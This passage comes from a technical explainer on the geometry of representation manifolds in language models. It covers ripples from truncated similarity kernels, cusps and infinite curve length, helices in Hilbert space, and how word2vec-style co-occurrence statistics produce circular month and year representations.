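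These rings are far stronger than those in the eight-point example, because truncation has removed nearly all of the target. The main peak is also much wider, so values 20 steps apart are clearly similar even if the target similarity vanished within a few steps.

Researchers who study superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap, call the same pattern interference. When a model has too few dimensions to give each range of counts its own orthogonal direction, the directions overlap, so a feature for one range also responds a little to others. Gurnee and colleagues equate this interference with the wider peak and the extra bands in the similarity matrix.

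### How many dimensions are enough

Truncating to too few dimensions loses information, but a recent theorem gives a number of dimensions that is sufficient, at least for the Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel. Dutta and Dutta (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds*, analyse random Fourier features. This method draws t frequencies at random from a Gaussian distribution and represents each point by a cosine and a sine at each frequency, giving 2t coordinates.

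Dutta and Dutta consider smooth manifolds of intrinsic dimension d. With high probability, about d²/ε² random frequencies, up to logarithmic factors, preserve the squared kernel distance between every pair of points to within a factor of 1 ± 2ε. The number of frequencies needed doesn't depend on how many points are sampled, and it depends only logarithmically on the dimension of the surrounding space, even for a curve that winds through all of that space. Their example is a "slow helix", a curve whose N coordinates are sines and cosines of N/2 different frequencies.

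For a curve, d is 1, so the theorem allows a very long list of values to be stored in a fixed number of dimensions. But it doesn't explain why a model would need only five or six dimensions. With ε = 0.1, the leading factor is 100 before constants or logarithms. The method also draws its frequencies at random, whereas truncation selects the strongest waves.

The exponential kernel has no comparable guarantee. Dutta and Dutta cite a 2023 proof by Cheng and colleagues that a small number of random features cannot keep the relative error low for kernels of this type. The approximation fails at very small gaps, where the squared distance is proportional to the gap under an exponential kernel but to the gap squared under any finite set of waves. The ratio of the approximate squared distance to the true one therefore approaches zero as the gap shrinks.

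### Small errors and large errors

The six-dimensional loop in the first table gained resolution from its faster waves. Even faster waves would separate neighbours further, but they would have a drawback that Shannon described for radio and telephone signals in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949). He treated each possible message as a point in one space and each transmitted signal as a point in another. Noise moves the signal a short distance, and the receiver has to work out which message produced it.

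If the message is a single number, the possible signals form a line. Shannon first draws this line in three dimensions, following circular arcs from the first axis to the second and then to the third, at a constant distance from the origin. This line is longer than a straight one, so noise of a given size corresponds to a smaller error in the message. The line can be much longer if it winds back and forth through the space, as in his second drawing, where it is folded to fill a square.

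Folding works only while the noise is smaller than the space between folds. When the noise is larger, the receiver cannot identify which stretch of the line the signal came from, and the decoded message may be badly wrong. Shannon calls this a threshold effect and argues that it occurs in any system that makes full use of the extra dimensions.

Ringing shows where a representation manifold folds back towards itself. The distances between the five-wave vectors in the eight-point example, each rescaled to length one, are as follows.

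| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.90 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.36 |

The point on the opposite side of the circle is closer than the points two or three steps away. A little noise causes confusion only between neighbours, but with enough noise, a jump across the circle becomes more likely than an error of two steps in a given direction. The analogy is limited because Shannon's receiver can search for the nearest point on the line, while the next step in a network may compute only a weighted sum of the coordinates.

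### Points that attract and repel

Truncation uses the eigenvectors of a chosen similarity matrix. To check whether ripples also arise without this step, Gurnee and colleagues ran a physical simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and numbered them in order around a loop. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbors in this order on each side and repels the other 87. They chose six to match the typical error of their character-count probes, which was about five characters.

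At every time step, the program adds up the forces on each point, applies damping and moves the point back onto the sphere. The points settle into a rippled loop even though the rules don't include sine waves, and their similarity matrix shows two rings.

The published formula does not quite match this description. It makes the attraction proportional to 1 − (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of steps between two points, so the attraction vanishes at three steps and becomes repulsion from four to six. Either the formula contains a misprint or the attractive zone was narrower than six steps.

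The loop's curvature and ringing both increase when the attractive zone is narrower or the sphere has more dimensions. A narrower zone leaves more pairs of points that repel one another, so the loop has to spread over more of the sphere, and a higher dimension gives it more room to spread. Gurnee and colleagues find that the loop approaches a space-filling curve, like the folded line in Shannon's square, as the number of points grows and the zone narrows.

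Extra dimensions increase ringing in the simulation because it uses only three to eight dimensions for 100 points, so each new dimension makes room for faster waves but not for all of them. With enough dimensions, ringing disappears from a truncated matrix. The eight-point example shows the same pattern, with no ringing for three waves, some for five, and none once every wave is present.

### The baseball seam

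In three dimensions, the points lie on the surface of an ordinary ball. With a wide attractive zone, they settle on a great circle, like an equator. Narrowing the zone pushes distant points apart and makes the loop longer, but it can't cross itself without bringing distant values together. Instead it swings up twice and down twice on its way around, like the seam of a baseball. A standard formula for such a curve is

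x = a cos θ + b cos 3θ, y = a sin θ − b sin 3θ, z = 2√(ab) sin 2θ.

The squares of the three coordinates always add up to (a + b)², so the curve stays on a sphere. If b is zero, the curve is the equator. To rise and fall twice without leaving the sphere, the curve also needs waves with three cycles in its other two coordinates.

The simulation often fails to find this shape from a random start. On a surface, a tangled loop usually crosses itself, and the points may get stuck there. Gurnee and colleagues suggest starting with a wide zone and then narrowing it, or letting the points settle in four dimensions before reducing to three.

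They compare the seam with Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plots of colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century. The resemblance is suggestive but gives little help in deciding between the explanations, because those plots show only the leading three components of much longer vectors. For a loop with translation symmetry, those three components already form a saddle that rises and falls twice.

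### An earlier toy model

Chris Olah and Joshua Batson had considered a related problem two years before, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Their toy model places a large number of features at equal intervals around a circle. Each training example has a random angle θ and a random strength m. A feature at angle φ takes the value

m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ is close enough to θ for the cosine to be positive on its central hump, and zero otherwise. A small network then has to compress the features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

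The length scale ℓ acts like the width of the attractive zone, since examples whose angles differ by more than πℓ share no active features. A smaller ℓ thus requires the network to distinguish positions that are closer together. The network learns its layout through training, with no prescribed forces between points.

Modell and colleagues quote Olah and Batson's remark that manifolds may be embedded "in more complex ways than their topology suggests" to achieve particular distances. The central idea of the later work is the same: a loop needs only two dimensions, but may need more if the distances between its points are prescribed. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah with predicting such ripples, which Gorton later observed in the curve detectors of Inception v1, an image model. These detectors respond to curved edges at particular angles.

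The 2023 note is weak evidence on its own. Olah and Batson called their results "extremely preliminary" and concentrated on a different effect, in which the network divides the circle into discrete units. They also suspected that what they saw at the smallest length scale was a failure of training.

### Sliding the curve along itself

A single linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) can move every value on a curve produced by truncation to the next value. The simulated curves generally lack this property.

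In Fourier coordinates, advancing any value by an angle α rotates its point by m × α in the plane of the wave with m cycles, regardless of the starting value. In the eight-point example, the matrix that advances all points by one step leaves the constant coordinate unchanged, rotates the first plane by 45° and the second by 90°.

Gurnee and colleagues prove this for truncated circles in general. In the full space, moving every coordinate one place around the circle turns each vector into the next. This shift only mixes waves of the same frequency, so it still works after truncation if the truncation keeps both the sine and the cosine at each frequency it includes. The saddle with coordinates cos θ, sin θ and cos 2θ doesn't meet this condition, because shifting its third coordinate requires sin 2θ, which is missing. The baseball seam also fails, because shifting its waves of one, two and three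 cycles would require six coordinates and it has only three.

The reverse also holds for closed loops. If a matrix maps the vector for each of N evenly spaced values to the vector for the next, applying it N times returns every vector to its starting point. Within the space the vectors span, and possibly in skewed axes, such a matrix can only rotate planes by fractions of a full turn, reverse directions or leave them unchanged, so the coordinates must be sine waves.

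Translation symmetry on a circle produces such a curve, whereas packing points onto a sphere does not in general. Finding a sliding map in a trained model would therefore be evidence for the symmetry. Gurnee and colleagues report attention heads (components that compare one token with others) in Claude 3.5 Haiku that shift the character-count curve in this way.

The extra dimensions may help the model compare quantities using the sliding map. To detect when the character count is five short of the line width, the model can slide one curve five steps along and take the inner product with the other. The inner product is largest when the two match. If each quantity were a single number, the inner product would be their ordinary product, which grows steadily with both numbers and doesn't peak when they match.

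On a scale with two ends, a rotation can't shift every value along the scale exactly. The ends give each wave a different frequency, so no two waves form the same-frequency pair that a rotation needs, and there is no value after the last one for it to shift to. A rotation can still approximate the shift well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, sines and cosines explain at most 10% less variance in the character-count curve than the same number of principal components.

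### What a linear readout can compute

Modell and colleagues give a broader argument for extra dimensions. Much of a network's computation is linear, and linear steps can compute only weighted sums of a vector's coordinates. The shape of the curve determines which functions of the underlying value these sums can produce.

If a single coordinate represents the value z, a weighted sum can produce only multiples of z, plus a constant, and a shallow arc on a sphere is enough. If the coordinates include z, z², z³, ..., zᵖ, a weighted sum can produce any polynomial in z up to degree p. Modell and colleagues need p + 2 dimensions for this: one for each power, one for the constant, and one to keep every vector at length one. The curve then has to bend through all p + 2 dimensions.

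The argument also works for sine waves. Suppose a readout should respond to one value in the eight-point example and ignore the rest. The weighted sums with the lowest squared error respond as follows.

| Steps from the chosen value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three waves | 0.375 | 0.302 | 0.125 | −0.052 | −0.125 |
| Five waves | 0.625 | 0.302 | −0.125 | −0.052 | 0.125 |

With three waves, the response to the neighbours is 80% of the response to the chosen value. With five, it is only 48%. The five-wave readout is much more selective, but it also rings.

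Modell and colleagues call the idea "a sensible working hypothesis", and its scope is limited. Networks also contain nonlinear steps that can turn a single coordinate into a peaked response, so a curve is convenient for producing such responses but not essential. The idea also doesn't predict a particular kind of wave. Polynomials work just as well in the original example, so the sine waves must come from something else, such as translation symmetry.

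### In what sense the ripples are optimal

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations "optimal", and at one point specify that the ringing is optimal "with respect to a simple physical model". The precise meaning of "optimal" differs between their two constructions.

The Eckart–Young theorem proves that no other set of vectors in k dimensions comes closer to the target matrix than the one truncation produces. This holds for the target that Gurnee and colleagues chose and for an error measure that weights every pair of values equally. The simulation gives a weaker guarantee, because its points move under a force law that Gurnee and colleagues also chose, and the points may settle into an arrangement that is only locally best.

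The choice of target matters because capacity and resolution alone don't lead to a smooth, slowly bending curve. If the only aim were to keep neighbours as far apart as possible in two dimensions, eight values could go around a circle three times instead of once, which would put neighbours 135° apart rather than 45°. This arrangement has better resolution and takes no extra dimensions, but values three steps apart are now the closest. The target and the force law both add the requirement that neighbouring values be similar.

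Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to match a similarity matrix, and prediction error may depend far more on distinguishing some pairs of values than others. Confusing 42 characters with 43 can increase the error a lot near the end of a line but barely changes it in the middle of a long one. Neither construction predicts how many dimensions a model will use for a quantity, because Gurnee and colleagues set that number by hand. The truncated curve would be optimal for a trained model only if prediction rewarded the assumed similarities, penalized all errors in them about equally and left the assumed number of dimensions available.

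Ringing in a trained model can also occur without truncation. In the months example with a strong extra cycle, the similarities ring even though the curve has every dimension it needs, because the kernel itself turns negative and then rises. To tell whether truncation caused the ringing, one has to know what the similarities would have been without a limit on dimensions.

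## How the smoothness of the similarity sets the curve's roughness and length

Translation symmetry turns the coordinates into waves, but it doesn't determine how strong the fast waves are. That depends mostly on the shape of the kernel at very small gaps. The Gaussian exp(−Δ²/2w²) and the exponential exp(−|Δ|/σ) both fall steadily with distance, but the Gaussian has a rounded top and gives a smooth curve of finite length. The exponential has a sharp point at zero, called a cusp, which makes its curve keep turning at ever smaller scales, and its length is infinite in the limit.

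The two main theories of representation manifolds differ on whether the similarity kernel has a cusp. Karkada and colleagues fit text with an exponential kernel, which has one, while the central theorem of Modell and colleagues holds only for kernels without one.

### Cusps and fast waves

The squared amplitude of the wave with wavenumber k is the integral of C(Δ) cos(kΔ) over all gaps. Each integration by parts brings out a factor of 1/k and leaves a term only where the kernel or one of its derivatives jumps. At a gap of zero, the slope of the exponential jumps from 1/σ to −1/σ, a change of 2/σ. The squared amplitude of a fast wave is therefore close to 2/(σk²), which agrees with the exact formula 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). The Gaussian has no jump in any derivative, so its squared amplitudes, which are proportional to exp(−w²k²/2), fall faster than any power of k.

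The numerical comparison uses a circle of circumference 2 with widths σ = 0.5 and w = 0.278, which give the second harmonic the same relative strength under both kernels.

| Cycles around the circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared amplitude, exponential | 1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| Squared amplitude, Gaussian | 1 | 0.32 | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

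The first four components correspond to the waves with one and two cycles, so a plot of those four would show the same shape for both kernels. The curves differ only in the later components.

### Infinite length

For unit vectors and small gaps, the squared distance 2(1 − C(Δ)) is about Δ²/w² under the Gaussian and 2|Δ|/σ under the exponential.

To measure the length of a curve, one can mark points along it, add up the straight-line distances between neighbours, and then repeat with more points. Over a range R cut into N small steps, the Gaussian total is N × R/(Nw) = R/w, whatever the value of N. The exponential total is N × √(2R/(Nσ)) = √(2NR/σ), which grows without limit. For R = 2 and w = σ = 1:

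| Number of steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, exponential | 6.0 | 19.9 | 63.2 | 200 |
| Length, Gaussian | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The difference comes from the angle between successive steps. Two small steps along the exponential curve cover about twice the squared distance of one, so by Pythagoras' theorem they are nearly at right angles. With steps of 0.1σ, the direction changes by about 93° each time, and smaller steps bring the angle closer to 90°. On the Gaussian curve, steps of 0.1w change direction by only about 10°, and the angle approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

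Summing over the waves gives the same result. A point moving around a circle of radius a in the plane of wavenumber k has speed ak. The squared speed along the curve is the sum of a²k² over all the planes. For the exponential, a² falls as 1/k², so every fast wave adds about the same amount and the sum diverges. For the Gaussian, the sum converges after a few terms.

No real representation has infinite length, because a language model has a limited number of dimensions and text mentions a limited number of years. In practice, a cusp makes the measured length depend on how finely the values are spaced.

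### Helices in Hilbert space

Mathematicians classified these curves long before anyone plotted a language model. Their setting was Hilbert space, which extends ordinary Euclidean geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Suzuki (2023), in *Analytic theories around the simplest screw*, defines a helix, or screw line, as a continuous curve on which the distance between two points depends only on the gap between their parameters. He traces the idea to Kolmogorov, who published on it in 1940, and to von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941), in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*. The simplest example is the ordinary spring (cos t, sin t, t), where two points separated by a gap Δ have

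squared distance = 2(1 − cos Δ) + Δ².

The cosine term comes from the circular motion and Δ² from the steady climb.

Every helix has a similar structure. Kar and Karnick (2013), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, restate the main theorem of von Neumann and Schoenberg, by which the possible squared distances are exactly those of the form

∫ sin²(tΔ)/t² dγ(t), with t running from 0 to infinity.

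Here γ is a non-decreasing function that gives the weight of each frequency, and the integral of 1/t² against γ from t = 1 to infinity must be finite. Since sin²(tΔ) equals (1 − cos 2tΔ)/2, each frequency above zero contributes the squared distance between two points on a circle. Any weight at t = 0 contributes a multiple of Δ², which corresponds to motion along a straight line. A helix is therefore a combination of circular motions in perpendicular planes, plus at most one straight motion.

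A translation-symmetric kernel always gives a helix, but not every helix comes from such a kernel. Kar and Karnick give the straight line as a counterexample. Distances under such a kernel are bounded, which rules out straight-line motion. From this they derive Bochner's theorem, which says that every continuous translation-symmetric kernel on the line is a mixture of cosines with non-negative weights. It is the counterpart of the Fourier result for values on a circle.

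The classification also connects roughness with dimension. *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) explains that a helix fits into d dimensions only if it has a finite number of frequencies, roughly d/2. For a small gap Δ, sin²(tΔ)/t² is close to Δ², so the total weight in γ is the squared speed of the curve. A finite number of frequencies gives a finite speed, so a helix of infinite length must occupy infinitely many dimensions.

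Such helices exist. Belton and colleagues include a proof of Schoenberg's result that if all the distances in a Hilbert space are raised to a power between 0 and 1, some set of points in Hilbert space has the resulting distances. On a line, the power ½ makes the squared distance between two points equal to their original gap. The exponential kernel gives approximately the same squared distance for small gaps, up to a constant factor. A discrete version of the curve starts at the origin and takes each unit step along a new axis. Points i and j then differ by one in |i − j| coordinates, so their squared distance is |i − j|, and every turn is 90°.

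Historical years cover only a finite stretch of such a curve. Suzuki cites Krein and Langer's result that any arc with the helix property extends to a full helix, but more than one set of frequencies may describe the same arc.

### When length in the model matches length in the concept

Modell and colleagues start from the distances within a concept instead of waves. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. This set can be a single point for something that is either present or absent, a tree for a hierarchy, or an interval or a circle for a continuous quantity. Hypothesis 1, described in the background section, is that these values correspond continuously and one-to-one to unit vectors.

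Hypothesis 2 concerns nearby values only. Within some small distance, the cosine similarity of two vectors must equal g(d²), where d is the distance between the values in the concept. The function g must have continuous second derivatives and a negative slope at zero. Theorem 1 then states that any path of finite length satisfies

length along the representation curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

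For the Gaussian kernel, g(r) = exp(−r/2w²), so the factor is 1/w, as in the calculation above.

The proof divides the path into many short steps. Half the squared distance between two unit vectors is one minus their cosine similarity. A Taylor expansion of g for one step therefore gives

½ × (distance between vectors)² = −g′(0)d² − ½g″(c)d⁴,

where c lies between 0 and d². Taking square roots shows that the distance between the vectors is √(−2g′(0)) × d, with an error of at most a constant times d². With n equal steps, each error is at most proportional to 1/n², so the total error is at most proportional to 1/n. It vanishes as the steps become shorter.

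The theorem lets an observer recover distances in a concept from lengths along the curve without knowing g, but it does not predict ripples, because all three loops of months from the background section satisfy it. After their vectors are rescaled to unit length, each loop has a constant length per radian of calendar angle, which is 1 for the flat circle, 1.61 for the loop with the weak extra cycle and 2.24 for the loop with the strong one.

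The exponential kernel does not satisfy Hypothesis 2. As a function of squared distance r, it is g(r) = exp(−√r/σ), whose slope tends to minus infinity as r approaches zero. The factor in the theorem would therefore be infinite, which agrees with the infinite length of the curve.

### Tests on years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested their theory on two OpenAI models. They took representations of the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, a language model released in 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks vectors down into a small number of active directions, to isolate the part of each vector related to years. The other was a text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They gave it the dates of the year and sentences that named the colour of an object. They removed pale or very bright colours, ambiguous names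 and some outliers.

To estimate lengths along the curve, they linked each vector to its K nearest neighbours and set each link's length to the straight-line distance between its ends. The shortest route between two vectors through this network approximates the path along the curve. They used the smallest K that kept the network connected, which was 10 when they checked the order of the years. Ranking the years by their distance from 1900 along the network put them almost perfectly in order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

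Recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones, so length along the curve was not proportional to the number of years. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), the logarithm of the time between that year and the model's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between distance on this scale and estimated length along the curve was 0.99.

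For dates, the correlation was 0.97 with ordinary distances around the calendar. Cosine similarity was inconsistent with calendar distance for dates far apart, but the hypothesis only applies locally. The evidence from colours for a circle of hues was weak.

These correlations are less decisive than they look. Plain distance and logarithmic distance correlate at about 0.93 across all pairs of years in the century, so plain distance would still correlate that well with the data if the logarithmic scale were exactly right. The evidence against plain years comes mainly from the visible bend in the plot. Modell and colleagues also adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed on the same vectors, although they took the 2019 from the release date rather than fitting it. A test on years outside the century, or on a model with a different release date, would be more convincing.

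The neighbour network also introduces errors. One false link between distant stretches of a curve creates a short cut that can ruin many of the estimated lengths. Modell and colleagues report that they often had to prune such links by hand.

### Is there a cusp?

A proportional relationship between the two lengths doesn't rule out a cusp. Under any translation-symmetric kernel, whether Gaussian or exponential, evenly spaced values have equal distances between neighbours, so the sum of those distances is proportional to the number of steps. Modell and colleagues also report how closely cosine similarity follows distance, using a coefficient that reaches 1 whenever similarity is an exact function of distance. For years on the logarithmic scale, it was 0.84. This coefficient can't detect a cusp either, because Gaussian and exponential kernels both make similarity an exact function of distance.

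Varying K would be more informative. With K = 10, a route can jump five values at a time. On a smooth, finely sampled curve, such a jump is about as long as five single steps, so changing K hardly affects the estimated length. If the similarity has a cusp, the jump is only about √5 (2.2) times as long as a single step, so the shortest route uses the longest jumps available, and the estimated length falls as K increases. Independent noise in the vectors has a similar effect, so an experimenter would need to measure the noise separately.

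The fits to text also provide little evidence about the kernel at small gaps, because Karkada and colleagues compared months at least one month apart and years at least one year apart. A kernel such as exp(−√(Δ²+ε²)/σ) is almost exponential for gaps much larger than ε but has a rounded top. After rescaling to unit vectors, its length factor is 1/√(εσ). Whole-year gaps can't determine ε if it is well below one year, so the continuous curve's length remains unknown.

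The comparison with text is weakest at a gap of zero, where the theorem needs the kernel to be smooth. The mismatch on the diagonal of the month matrix does not change the order of the waves, but it affects lengths, because the distance between neighbours depends on the difference between the diagonal and the entry next to it.

Karkada and colleagues also note that the kernel they fitted is not strictly the one that determines the word vectors. The matrix of text statistics has negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of similarities between vectors cannot have, and the word vectors reflect a version with those signs reversed. As a result, the theory predicts the relative amplitudes of the waves well but usually misses their absolute scale, which the length factor depends on.

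An exact exponential and Hypothesis 2 are both idealizations, and they can't both hold for the same vectors. But the measurements supporting them come from different systems. The exponential describes word counts in Wikipedia, while the lengths come from GPT-2 small and a text-embedding model.

### What truncation changes

Modell and colleagues usually had to project their vectors onto a few dimensions before the lengths matched a simple concept. For the text embeddings, they kept the first few principal components, without centring. The year vectors needed no projection because the sparse autoencoder had already confined them to a few dimensions.

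Formally, truncation removes the contradiction. A finite sum of cosines has no cusp, so on a circle any truncated kernel satisfies Hypothesis 2 near zero, provided that the truncation keeps both waves of each frequency and the vectors are rescaled to length one. But the number of waves kept now determines the length. For the circle of circumference 2, before any rescaling, the lengths relative to the loop with only the slowest pair are:

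| Highest number of cycles kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, exponential | 1 | 1.51 | 1.90 | 2.52 | 3.65 | 5.23 |
| Length, Gaussian | 1 | 1.51 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Three or four frequencies are enough to measure the curve's true length if the kernel is Gaussian. With an exponential kernel, the measured length has no true value to approach, so the factor √(−2g′(0)) depends as much on the experimenter's cut-off as on the model.

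A cusp would not explain why truncation was necessary, since the lengths of an untruncated exponential curve are proportional too. Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because they often show clear structure. They propose instead that similarity in the model depends on more than position on a circle of dates or hues. For example, two dates might be similar because both are public holidays, which calendar distance does not reflect.

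Truncation also distorts the spacing on an open scale. Suppose we keep only the leading two centred components of the exponential kernel with σ = 1 on the range from −1 to 1. The resulting arch has a speed of 1.16 at its midpoint, 1.46 halfway to either end and 0.55 at the ends, even though the kernel depends only on the distance between positions. A length test on this arch would wrongly suggest that the model spaces values more closely near both ends.

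GPT-2 small stretches the spacing of years only at the recent end, which this distortion can't explain. With evenly spaced values and a translation-symmetric kernel, each component is symmetric or antisymmetric about the midpoint, so truncation affects both ends equally. The stretching therefore suggests that the kernel itself is not translation-symmetric in plain years, which the logarithmic scale may correct. But Karkada and colleagues got a good match with plain years for word vectors trained on Wikipedia, so the appropriate scale may depend on the model or its training text.

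## Where the similarity comes from in text

The derivations so far start from a given kernel and work out the curve. For words such as months and years, researchers can measure the kernel in a corpus without looking inside a network. A model that learns only from co-occurrence counts will give two pairs of words about the same similarity if the words in one pair appear together about as often, relative to chance, as the words in the other.

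### Learning from pair counts

The best-known word-embedding program, word2vec, slides a window along a large body of text and records pairs of words that appear in it together. For each recorded pair, it creates k false pairs by keeping the first word and drawing a partner at random, with common words more likely to be drawn. It then trains the model to distinguish the real pairs from the false ones.

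The model gives each word a word vector, used when the word comes first in a pair, and a context vector, used when it comes second. It takes the inner product x of the first word's word vector and the second word's context vector, and gives the pair a probability of σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of being real. Training adjusts the vectors to raise x for real pairs and lower it for false ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated where these two pressures balance. Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text, and chance alone would produce it m times. The program will then generate about km false copies of it, and the pair contributes

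n log σ(x) + km log σ(−x)

to the total that training maximizes. The derivative is zero when n σ(−x) = km σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best inner product is

x = log(n/m) − log k.

The first term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). In terms of probabilities,

PMI(i, j) = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is the probability that a pair drawn from the windows consists of words i and j, and P_i is the overall frequency of word i. A pair that occurs 40 times when chance predicts 10 has a PMI of log 4, or 1.39. The second term is the same for every pair, and it vanishes if k = 1.

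The word vectors and context vectors therefore multiply to give the PMI matrix with a constant subtracted from every entry. Training factorizes this matrix without ever constructing it.

This result requires enough dimensions to set every inner product independently. With fewer, the model can't match the target for every pair, and errors on frequent pairs increase the loss more than errors on rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained models with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the objective ended between 6% and 39% away from its optimal value. The PMI matrix is also awkward to work with, because its entry is minus infinity for any two words that never occur together.

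### A bounded version of PMI

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec loss with an approximation that holds when the inner products are small. A short calculation shows how this changes the target. For small x, log σ(x) is close to −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. With one false pair for each real one, the loss for words i and j becomes a constant plus

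−½(P_ij − P_iP_j) x + ⅛(P_ij + P_iP_j) x².

This is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

The numerator is the real co-occurrence minus the co-occurrence expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, write the same quantity as 2 tanh(½ PMI), which shows that it always lies between −2 and 2.

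| Co-occurrence relative to chance | 0 | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | −∞ | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| M* | −2 | −1.20 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

The two measures differ by less than 4% for words that occur together between half and twice as often as chance predicts. For strongly associated words, M* is much smaller.

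Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that training on the approximate loss closely resembles word2vec in how the vectors develop and how well they perform on language tasks. The approximation also let them calculate the final vectors from the counts alone. Weighting all pairs of words equally, instead of by P_ij + P_iP_j as in the parabola above, simplifies the problem further. Training then minimizes the sum of (w_i · w_j − M*_ij)² over all pairs. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

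If the vectors have enough dimensions and M* has no negative eigenvalues, the similarity matrix of the month vectors is the part of M* whose rows and columns are both months. We can then predict the months' curve using only how often the months occur together.

### A hidden season

Karkada and colleagues state translation symmetry as an assumption about these counts:

P_ij = P_i P_j × (a function of the distance between i and j).

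The assumption concerns the ratio to chance rather than the raw count, so it can hold even when a text mentions some months far more often than others. Because M* depends only on this ratio, it has the same symmetry.

They then derive the assumption from a simpler idea. Many words have a season: "ski" is more common in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Let t be the time of year that a passage concerns, whether or not the passage mentions it. Word i then occurs with probability

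P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i)).

Here t_i is the word's place in the year, and g is a symmetric bump that peaks at zero. The bump has the same shape for every word and averages to zero over the year.

Suppose g(t) = 0.8 cos(30° × t), with t in months, "ski" placed at January and "December" at December. In passages about January, "ski" occurs at 1.8 times its usual rate and "December" at 1.69 times. In passages about July, they occur at 0.2 and 0.31 times their usual rates. If the words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, their rates multiply, so they occur together at 3.05 times the chance rate in January passages and 0.06 times in July passages. Averaged over the twelve months, they occur together at 1.28 times the chance rate.

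For any two words, the average over the year is

average of (1 + g(t − t_i))(1 + g(t − t_j)) = 1 + average of g(t − t_i) g(t − t_j).

The terms with a single g drop out because g averages to zero. Moving both words forward by the same number of months only changes which passages contribute which products, and the average covers the whole year either way. The last term can therefore depend only on the gap t_i − t_j. If K denotes this term as a function of the gap,

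PMI(i, j) = log(1 + K(t_i − t_j)).

In the example, K(Δ) is 0.32 cos(30° × Δ).

| Pair | Months apart | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ski, December | 1 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| beach, August | 1 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| April, June | 2 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| October, December | 2 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| ski, August | 5 | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| ski, beach | 6 | 0.68 | −0.39 |

In this model, the text doesn't need any sentences that compare two months or put them in order. The circle can remain even after Karkada and colleagues remove all the month pairs from the counts, which they explain by the many other words that are also associated with a season.

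Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A phrase such as "from April to June" contains both month names because the writer needed both, which the season of the passage doesn't explain. Giving g the same shape for every word is also a simplification. If "ski" has a shorter season than "beach", the similarity of two words depends on the words themselves as well as on how far apart they fall in the year.

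The derivation shows why the kernel depends only on distance, but not why it should be exponential. Each Fourier coefficient of K is the square of the corresponding coefficient of g, so a narrower season produces stronger harmonics. But an exponential kernel has a cusp at zero distance, and K has one only if g jumps or spikes. Even the pointed bump exp(−|t|/s) gives K a rounded top, proportional to (1 + |Δ|/s) exp(−|Δ|/s) when the season is short compared with the year. K would have a cusp if people used a word at a constant rate within fixed dates and at a lower rate outside them, but not if its use rose and fell gradually.

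Real words also differ in many ways unrelated to the calendar. Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, had already studied how co-occurrence leads to analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Their model uses hidden attributes with two values, for example male or female, and Karkada and colleagues combine such attributes with a season. If each property changes co-occurrence by its own factor, the factors multiply in the ratio and their logarithms add in the PMI. The seasonal waves and the attributes then have separate eigenvectors, so the circle still forms in its own subspace. The proof assumes a vocabulary with a word for every combination of season and attributes, which no language has.

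### Months and years in Wikipedia

To test the symmetry, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They discarded articles shorter than 200 words, leaving 3.37 million, and kept only the 25,000 most frequent words, which left 2.72 billion words of text. Their window reached 16 words in each direction, and the weight of a pair fell from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for words 16 places apart. The original word2vec program weights pairs similarly, because it varies the size of its window at random.

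They computed M* from this text and took the word vectors from its eigenvectors, without running word2vec. The close match between predicted and measured curves therefore supports the assumed symmetry, but it does not test whether training factorizes M*. The evidence for that comes from the earlier comparison with word2vec.

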